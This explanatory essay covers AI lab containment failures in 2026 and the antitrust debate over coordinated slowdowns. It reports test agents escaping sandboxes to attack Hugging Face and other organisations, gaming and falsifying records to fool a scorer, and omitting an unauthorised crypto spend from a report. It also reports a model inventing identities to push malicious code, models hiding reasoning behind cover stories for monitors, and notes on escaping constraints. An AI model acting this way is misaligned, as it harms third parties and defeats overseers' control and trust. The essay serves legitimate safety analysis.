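# Should AI labs ship when they cannot contain their test models, and should competition law let them slow down together?

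## The two questions and the terms they depend on

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. During 2026, models that several labs were still testing got onto computers outside their tests, and in some cases attacked other organisations' systems. These incidents led to two disputes. The first is whether a company that cannot keep its test models inside their tests should stop releasing models, or even stop training them. The second is whether rival labs should be free to agree on a slower pace, which competition law may forbid.

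In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of several rival labs backed him the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On 24 November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported alarm among the labs' staff, citing more than two dozen sources. On 30 November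 Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*.

### From training run to product

The first stage of training a large language model is pretraining. Engineers run an enormous amount of text through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that this stage is the longest and most expensive, and that it gives the model its basic abilities. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the lab gives the model tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks now require the model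 to operate a computer, so it can be acting on real machines well before anyone outside the lab has heard of it.

Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. A lab needs to know how its finished product will behave with every safeguard in place, but it also needs to know the most that the model could do without them, so testers have to take the safeguards off. A public chatbot will normally refuse to break into a network, which leaves testers unable to determine whether the model could have done it. Researchers therefore often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running without guardrails in a test of hacking ability. Cyber evaluations commonly run models this way, so the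 most dangerous version of a model may be one that customers never use.

Labs also use their models themselves before selling them, which is called internal deployment. Staff use a model to write code, run experiments or generate training data. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code. Some models are only ever used internally. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its employees used heavily and that it had no plans to offer to outsiders. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

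Internal deployment also matters because much of the code in question goes into building the next model. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei cites its arrival and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons for wanting to slow down.

Release is the last stage, and it often happens gradually. Anthropic tested its Mythos model internally in early 2026 while giving access to a very small outside group, then widened the group without opening the model to everyone. It had never formally planned to make that version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). "Shipping" can mean giving access to a handful of vetted organisations or to any paying customer, and an objection to general access may have little force against limited access.

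### Sandboxes and containment

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a lab runs a model so that its actions stay inside. In a hacking test, it might hold a few dummy servers for the model to attack, with no route to the internet or only a narrow, filtered one. Containment is broader and covers all the technical and organisational measures that keep a test model from acting on systems outside its test: the sandbox, control of passwords and access keys, monitoring of agents, the means of shutting a run down, and checks before a run starts.

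The broader word is needed because containment can fail even when the sandbox is well designed, or when there is no real sandbox. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that the company had meant to isolate. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes an Anthropic test in which an outside contractor told the models that they were in a simulation but left them connected to the real internet, so no model had to break through anything. One of them, Mythos, said in its reasoning that it was fairly confident the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic and Meta have both reported escape behaviour in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so the problem is not limited to one company, though the causes differ a good deal from case to case.

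Containment is also different from alignment, the work of making a model's behaviour match what people intend and value. Containment limits what a model can reach if its behaviour doesn't match. A lab that was sure of its model's alignment could accept an imperfect sandbox. No lab is sure, and a test model is by definition one whose behaviour the lab has not finished checking.

Most industries test unfinished products, and the tester usually bears the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on standards for controlling AI, told Transformer that the Hugging Face attack was more like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so the accident is a public issue and not just an internal one for the lab.

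### Four things that "stopping" can mean

People who say that a lab should stop may have any of four acts in mind, and each one deals with a different danger.

A lab that declines to release a model gives up revenue, but the model keeps running and employees keep using it. Holding a model back protects the public from customers who would misuse it and from mistakes it would make in daily use. It does not by itself keep a test model inside its test. The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic accident both happened during evaluations, not customer use. When the November reports raised the question of whether the newest models should stay internal for good, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

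A lab can also stop using a model internally. In 2026 OpenAI temporarily withdrew an unreleased research model that, among other things, had hacked its way onto the internet and published benchmark results it had been instructed to keep private. The company improved its safeguards and then resumed using the model inside the lab. A lab can instead bar only one use of a model. In his November essay Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The legislation he has in mind would impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. During either wait, a lab could still use the new model for other work, including safety research.

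A lab can also hold off training its next model. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next flagship from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it if safety progress by January did not satisfy him. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to train no new frontier models at all. Existing models would remain under either approach, and any of them could still escape a badly built test.

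The last possibility is pacing, which means letting capabilities grow, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The idea predates the current dispute. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.

A speed limit needs a speedometer, however, and capability has no agreed unit. OpenAI's November proposal leans on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. To compute it, one takes a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up the probability p that the model gave to each token before seeing it:

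perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Under OpenAI's plan, a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold, with perplexity and other evaluations showing where the thresholds lie. Two labs' perplexity figures are comparable only if both measure the same text in the same way. A model that predicts text well also can't necessarily break into a server, which is presumably why OpenAI wants the other evaluations too.

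The word "pause" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a temporary stop in training, internal deployment or release. When Amodei announced the six-week delay in a November essay, he also wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent, because he rejects a general halt to AI development but accepts postponing one training run at one company.

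His critics think the distinction holds him to too low a standard. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first understood Amodei to be proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when he thought the only sensible choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. The two disagree about whether the extra time would help anyone see where the danger lies. Amodei thinks researchers can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, slowing down is worth a lot, but if the extra time doesn't improve researchers' understanding, it only delays the disaster.

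### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, aims to keep sellers competing for customers, because competition tends to bring lower prices and better products. Courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals to make less or to improve their products more slowly (output restrictions), because customers lose the chance to switch to a competitor who tries harder. A firm that cuts back on its own leaves its competitors free to win over its customers.

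US officials have applied this thinking directly to AI. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, that a competitive environment "is a prerequisite for innovation". Pacing conflicts with that view. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an opponent could characterise a joint commitment to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The type of agreement matters here, because a shared promise to withhold finished models keeps products off the market today, while a shared standard for building sandboxes need not.

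A lab could avoid the difficulty by stopping alone, but the labs say this would put them at too great a disadvantage and achieve too little. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the choice as slowing down and falling behind, or pressing ahead and losing control. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Six weeks is a substantial delay, according to Amodei, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (his figures are in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report). And if the cautious lab falls behind, the most capable models will come from a less cautious one, so the lab asks the others to stop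 too. Making that request to a government is lobbying, but if a rival accepts it, the result may be an illegal agreement. Amodei therefore wants at least a "waiver", meaning an exemption from competition law for such cooperation.

Not everyone accepts that one lab's problem leads to a problem for all of them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, points out that labs which want to slow down can do so without approval. The subscribers who are suing similarly say they do not object to a company slowing its own progress. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting the safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But his remark was about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety, and a lab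 can do much of that without slowing its research.

How far Sacks is right depends on the danger in question. When a test agent breaks into a stranger's servers, the lab that ran the test caused the harm and could have prevented it by not running the test, whatever its competitors were doing. Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for him. If one lab refrains from it while four others continue, they will build the same systems a little later.

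## How test models reached outside systems in 2026

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a collection of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified security hole and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with its filters against hacking switched off.

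Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct route to the internet. To let agents install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared internal server that stored software packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to break into the server to get files it needed for a spreadsheet and couldn't otherwise reach. Within days, other agents were leaving one another notes on the server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. A team inside OpenAI saw some of this at the time.

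On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

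By 8 July agents were online again, through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. The fullest account of their behaviour over the next five days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and written reasoning.

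By one count, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched were on a new message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had joined. One agent began assigning tasks and eventually coordinated hundreds of others. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents found a way into the company's servers. About 700 took part in the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's live systems to having administrator control over several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared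 to be linked to hacking tests.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July an alarm went off about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role to Hugging Face on 20 July and to the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had known about the attack for at least a week before OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried it out.

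### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the answers online. Hugging Face's investigators, who reconstructed about 17,600 actions on their side, thought much the same. METR concluded instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not built any such check into its version of the test, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

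Most of these agents had tasks that they probably couldn't have completed honestly. OpenAI's tests include 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability.

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified vulnerability, and METR found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Some ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments for the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain entries that agents falsified. These were small trials, and the reasoning behind them was always about deceiving the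 scorer, never a human.

METR had better evidence about motive than Hugging Face, whose investigators could see what the agents did but not the reasoning behind it. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR's investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own report, prepared with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

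### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's announcement and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside firm, had built tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

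In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

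The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. It began informing the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The search had missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR and disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a brief summary of press coverage. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

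Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", since Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript while changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults, "biased reasoning" in favour of carrying on and "recklessness" in pursuit of the task.

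In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model kept attacking in most reruns.

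### A test with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise with some of the same models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

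In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute ended all the runs within about an hour. It published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

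In AISI's tests, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These counts don't give a reliable failure rate for either model, because one agent left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and reused. Under AISI's conditions, Mythos 5 agents tried to hide evidence and coordinated with each other, whereas Anthropic reported finding neither behavior in its own four incidents.

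### What came to light in the autumn

OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes by September. But according to a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these allegations.

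Other cases came out in October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), quoting Reuters, reported that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two weeks later, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reported that models OpenAI had asked to look up public data had broken into live systems and taken records that weren't public. Another model, which lacked the funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

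These cases weaken the argument that models behave this way only in hacking tests. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. But nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack a data portal, and the first known attempt on OpenAI's package server came from an agent whose task was to fill in a spreadsheet.

There may be many more incidents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made only 27 of these cases public. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack, so this count can't be compared with Anthropic's four.

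The table lists the incidents whose timelines are reasonably clear. Time to detection runs from the first intrusion or unsanctioned act until the organisation running the test noticed. Time to disclosure runs from detection until the organisation told the public.

| Date (2026) | Tester | What was meant to hold | What failed | Harm | Time to detection | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
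| January | Anthropic | Supposedly offline test built by Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | Administrator access to an outside system; exposure of personal information | About seven months | Under six weeks |
| From April | Anthropic | Supposedly offline tests built by Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | Breaches at three organisations; malicious package on 15 systems | Up to about three months | 6 days |
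| 8–13 July | OpenAI | Sandboxes without direct internet access | Flaws in a shared server; weak response to earlier warnings | Control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems; theft of private code | 12 days | 1 day |
| 25–28 July | AISI | The models' own restraint, since internet access was deliberate | That restraint; no live monitoring | No real-world harm found | Up to 3 days | 7 days |
| 20 September | OpenAI, as California alleges | Strengthened sandbox | Sandbox; run did not stop automatically | Unauthorised use of an outside chatbot | Minutes, then two hours to stop the run | Public by 16 November, when California sued |

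### Careless labs and unruly models

The trouble often began when an agent could not complete its task by the permitted route. Many of OpenAI's agents were attacking security holes that could not get them to their goal. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules. In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target. These were mistakes in setting up the tests, as was the open connection in Irregular's environment. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. OpenAI did isolate its sandboxes, but the isolation was weak because so many of them connected to the same server.

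Monitoring was thin at all three organizations over the summer. OpenAI caught its agents only after they had attacked its own infrastructure, Anthropic had to search old records, and AISI was alerted by general network security because nobody was watching the test. More monitoring would not necessarily have caught everything. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken insistence that everything was simulated.

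No investigator has found a model with an aim of its own. The agents were pursuing the flag or the passing score, and they used forbidden or reckless means to get it. The agents that gave up their own scores for the group come closest to an exception, though even they were helping others cheat on the same test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the models were at fault and calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

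To divide the blame, it helps to ask whether a well-behaved model would have done damage in the same test, and whether the same model would have done damage in a well-built test. Anthropic's January incident and the one involving its internal model look mostly like carelessness by the lab and its contractor, because a model that is told it is offline and given no limits on where it may look can do harm for a while in good faith. Opus 4.7 behaved worse, since it recognised that the company was real and almost never questioned whether it had permission. But in reruns, it was much less likely to proceed when given hints that the attack was unauthorised, so clear instructions might have prevented most of the damage.

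Anthropic and Mythos 5 were both at fault. Anthropic left the connection open, and the model then explained away repeated signs that its victims were real.

The Hugging Face attack shows both faults in a more serious form. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about, but it had known since June that its agents were hunting for such flaws. It also restarted the tests two days after finding that the agents had taken over the server. The agents knowingly broke explicit rules. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a later Reuters report that staff had taken worries about internal security to OpenAI's executives and board. Reuters's sources said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check each time. OpenAI replied that it regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.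 Much of the worry was about leaks and theft by people, so the report is only indirect evidence about the sandboxes.

AISI's case is the closest to a clear example of a model misbehaving. The institute blames itself for leaving internet access open and for not revisiting that choice as models improved. But the agent also invented colleagues to push malicious code on strangers, which a human contractor with the same access would not normally do, and in some runs it misbehaved even though it had the instructions to solve the task properly. The data-portal and wallet cases look similar, as far as the published details go. If California is right about 20 September, that incident again involved both a model that broke out and a lab that was slow to stop it.

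Labs are responsible for how they train models that misbehave. When OpenAI reviewed the training of its research model, it found that agents had received rewards for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to access, and that both behaviors had increased during training. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning in training, but they did not become more frequent as training continued, and it has not identified a single root cause.

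## The argument that a lab which cannot contain its models should not ship

Companies should not release technology that they can't control. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in Joe Biden's White House, summed up the case that way in November, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Her remark runs together two kinds of control. OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of models inside hacking tests. Whether they can control a finished product is a separate matter, so the argument needs a step that leads from one to the other:

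1. Labs' test models have repeatedly attacked outside systems, and the labs running the tests did not prevent it.
2. A lab with this record has no good grounds for believing that its next release will be safe.
3. Releasing a powerful model without such grounds exposes people to a serious risk that they have not accepted.
4. A lab should not expose people to a serious risk if waiting would reduce it at a reasonable cost.
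5. Therefore a lab that cannot contain its test models should not release new ones until it has better grounds.

The incidents of 2026 bear out premise 1. Premise 4 depends on how much is lost by waiting and how much waiting would fix. The argument rests mostly on premise 2, which people defend in two ways. The first is the argument from judgement, that the escapes show the lab to be a poor judge of its own models, and the same lab decides whether the product is safe. The second is the argument from resemblance, that the product comes out of much the same training as the model that escaped and probably shares its tendencies.

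Other people find the conclusion too weak. They argue that if models are dangerous while a lab trains and uses them, premise 3 and the conclusion should cover training or running a model as well as releasing it. This argument from training leads to a far more drastic demand than not shipping.

### A lab that misjudged its own tests

To decide whether a model is fit for release, a lab has to estimate what the model can do, how it will behave and whether its safeguards will hold. In June and July OpenAI was wrong about all three with its own test agents, and it kept testing despite several warnings. Outsiders therefore have less reason to believe OpenAI if it says its next product is fit for release.

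*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, blames OpenAI for relying on a fixed assessment of the model's intent, made when the test began. He argues that a long task can create new risks as it goes on, so the lab should reassess whenever the model gains a new ability. A release decision is also an assessment made at the start, and the product then runs for months, connected to tools that customers choose and that the lab may never have tested.

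One objection is that running a hacking test and approving a product are different jobs. If a drug company lets a virus escape from its laboratory, the laboratory is badly run, but that isn't much evidence against the pills the company sells. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity expert Junade Ali attributes the escape to the test's set-up, in which OpenAI gave a hacking agent indirect access to the internet. If that fully explains the escape, OpenAI should fix its tests but can keep selling its products.

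How far this helps OpenAI depends on the failure in question. A flaw in one server is weak evidence about the company's products. A slow reaction to warnings is stronger evidence, because a lab also has to notice when a released model misbehaves and withdraw it quickly. Ali's diagnosis is also awkward for the company because the more the people who set up the test are to blame, the more reason there is to doubt their judgement, even if there is less reason to fear the model's character.

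Money can also distort judgement. Employees at frontier labs told Mills, for the Axios report of 24 November, that they fear executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are and will choose profits over safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a lab under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his claim is a prediction about how the company will behave under pressure.

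One way to limit a lab's bias in judging its own models is to set the rules before it has to decide on a release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, when Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were getting close to the limits that the labs had set themselves. They wanted "intolerable risk thresholds", measurable points at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible, so that a lab would already have a reason to refuse a release. Their own recommendations, in a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, cover eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and models acting autonomously. Government, academics and civil society would help to set the thresholds and leave a margin of safety for uncertainty. Companies have an interest in setting the thresholds for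 their own products too high, which is why food and drug companies are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety.

The Hugging Face attack showed that it also matters who applies a threshold. OpenAI's policy committed it to "halt further development" of any model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts thought the models in the attack may have crossed that line. OpenAI did not respond when Platformer asked whether they had, although it had told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review. If only the lab can declare a threshold crossed, the threshold is a poor check on a lab whose judgement is in doubt.

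Thresholds set by outsiders would still require judgement. Newman and colleagues would accept a severe risk if a lab had "adequately mitigated" it, and someone has to decide what is adequate. An outsider could also get this wrong, but would not have a product waiting to go on sale.

Defenders of release also reply that poor judgement inside the lab is a reason to let outsiders see the model sooner, because millions of users will find faults that a few hundred employees missed. OpenAI has long favoured this approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps and learning from each one. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that the method works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would meet that condition. Mills's sources say that both labs' unreleased models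 are now far more powerful than anything on sale, so the next step would be large. Releasing a model to find its faults is also a worse plan when those faults could do serious harm.

A lab can also open its models to scrutiny without releasing them, by giving investigators access to its records. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face agents comes from METR's investigation inside OpenAI, and Anthropic found its January incident while gathering transcripts for METR. Release will still expose some faults that investigators would miss, because a handful of people can't match the variety of ways customers use a model. But for the most dangerous behaviour, access to a lab's records has so far been very productive.

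The argument from judgement gives outsiders a good reason to stop relying on a lab's assurances, but it doesn't show that the product is dangerous. An independent assessor could look at the same model and approve it.

### A product that resembles the model that escaped

Some direct evidence supports the argument from resemblance, which is about the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, was a commercial product at the time. Some unreleased models also later become products, and in August Sam Altman said that OpenAI's were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

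Mills's sources describe two problems that would remain however carefully a lab configured its tests. The first is that as models become more capable, they get better at gaming the rewards used in reinforcement learning, which can include bypassing safety restrictions when that earns a higher score. The second is that researchers are becoming less able to see how models reach their answers. Labs have checked for bad behavior by having models write out their reasoning step by step. The sources say that the most advanced internal models now show less of that reasoning, and that some hide it entirely or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a lab could ship a model with a bad tendency without knowing it.

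These claims are hard to assess. Mills had more than two dozen sources, and neither company's reply, as she quotes it, denies what they told her. But the sources are anonymous, and she gives no model names, test results or frequencies for the hidden reasoning. METR's published investigation found agents falsifying records, though only to fool an automated scorer, not a person. Without data from the labs, outsiders can't tell whether the newest models are worse than the ones METR examined or the sources are describing something milder than it sounds.

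The best defence of the labs is that released models have safeguards that test models lack. GPT-5.6 Sol's anti-hacking filters were off when it attacked Hugging Face, but they are on for customers. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack. In August, Anthropic similarly told Axios that its guardrails prevent misaligned behaviour.

This reply works well for cases where a customer asks for help with a crime, but less well for cases where a model adopts a forbidden method on its own while doing a harmless task. OpenAI's models broke into live data portals after someone had asked them to look up public information. A filter that screens requests would have let that request through, but one that monitors the model's actions might have stopped the break-in if it had detected it.

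The evidence that safeguards work also comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Coxon told Axios that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the lab learns little about how it will treat customers.

Test behavior could also overstate the danger of shipping a model. Claude Mythos 5 did its damage while insisting that it was in a simulation, so it might take more care with systems it knew were real. Anthropic's reruns offer only limited reassurance about this.

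Executives at both companies also answer that more powerful models seem to be better at following users' intentions most of the time, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. She adds that the consequences can be more severe when such a model does depart from those intentions. A lower failure rate may not make up for that, because release gives a model many more chances to fail. A model that goes badly wrong once in a million tasks would do so a hundred times a week if it handled a hundred million tasks a week.

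Because a lab's test model resembles its product, critics have good reason to demand evidence of how the product behaves with its safeguards on, doing ordinary work for people who never mention hacking. The resemblance is a weaker reason to block every release, since the lab might be able to supply that evidence for one model and not for another.

### A danger that begins before release

The worried insiders in Mills's report disagree about what labs should do. Some would stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only inside the labs. Others want companies to stop training new models entirely, because they aren't convinced that anyone will find a way to control them. Still others think the control problems can be fixed.

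Anthropic's reply to the first group is that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The record supports the company's position, since keeping the research models off the market would not have prevented any of the break-ins.

But the reply concedes that a model can be dangerous inside the lab, so the lab needs either much better control over it or a very good reason for having trained it. Anthropic is betting on control, and says that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. People who want training to stop could accept all of its statement and disagree only about whether that control will arrive in time.

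Meanwhile, employees keep using the models, as Axios reported of Anthropic's Model 2. Transformer describes how this could go wrong less visibly than a break-in. A model that writes research code could alter figures, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. This would be hard to catch, because researchers don't know the right answer in advance. Transformer doesn't claim that such sabotage has happened, but it cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

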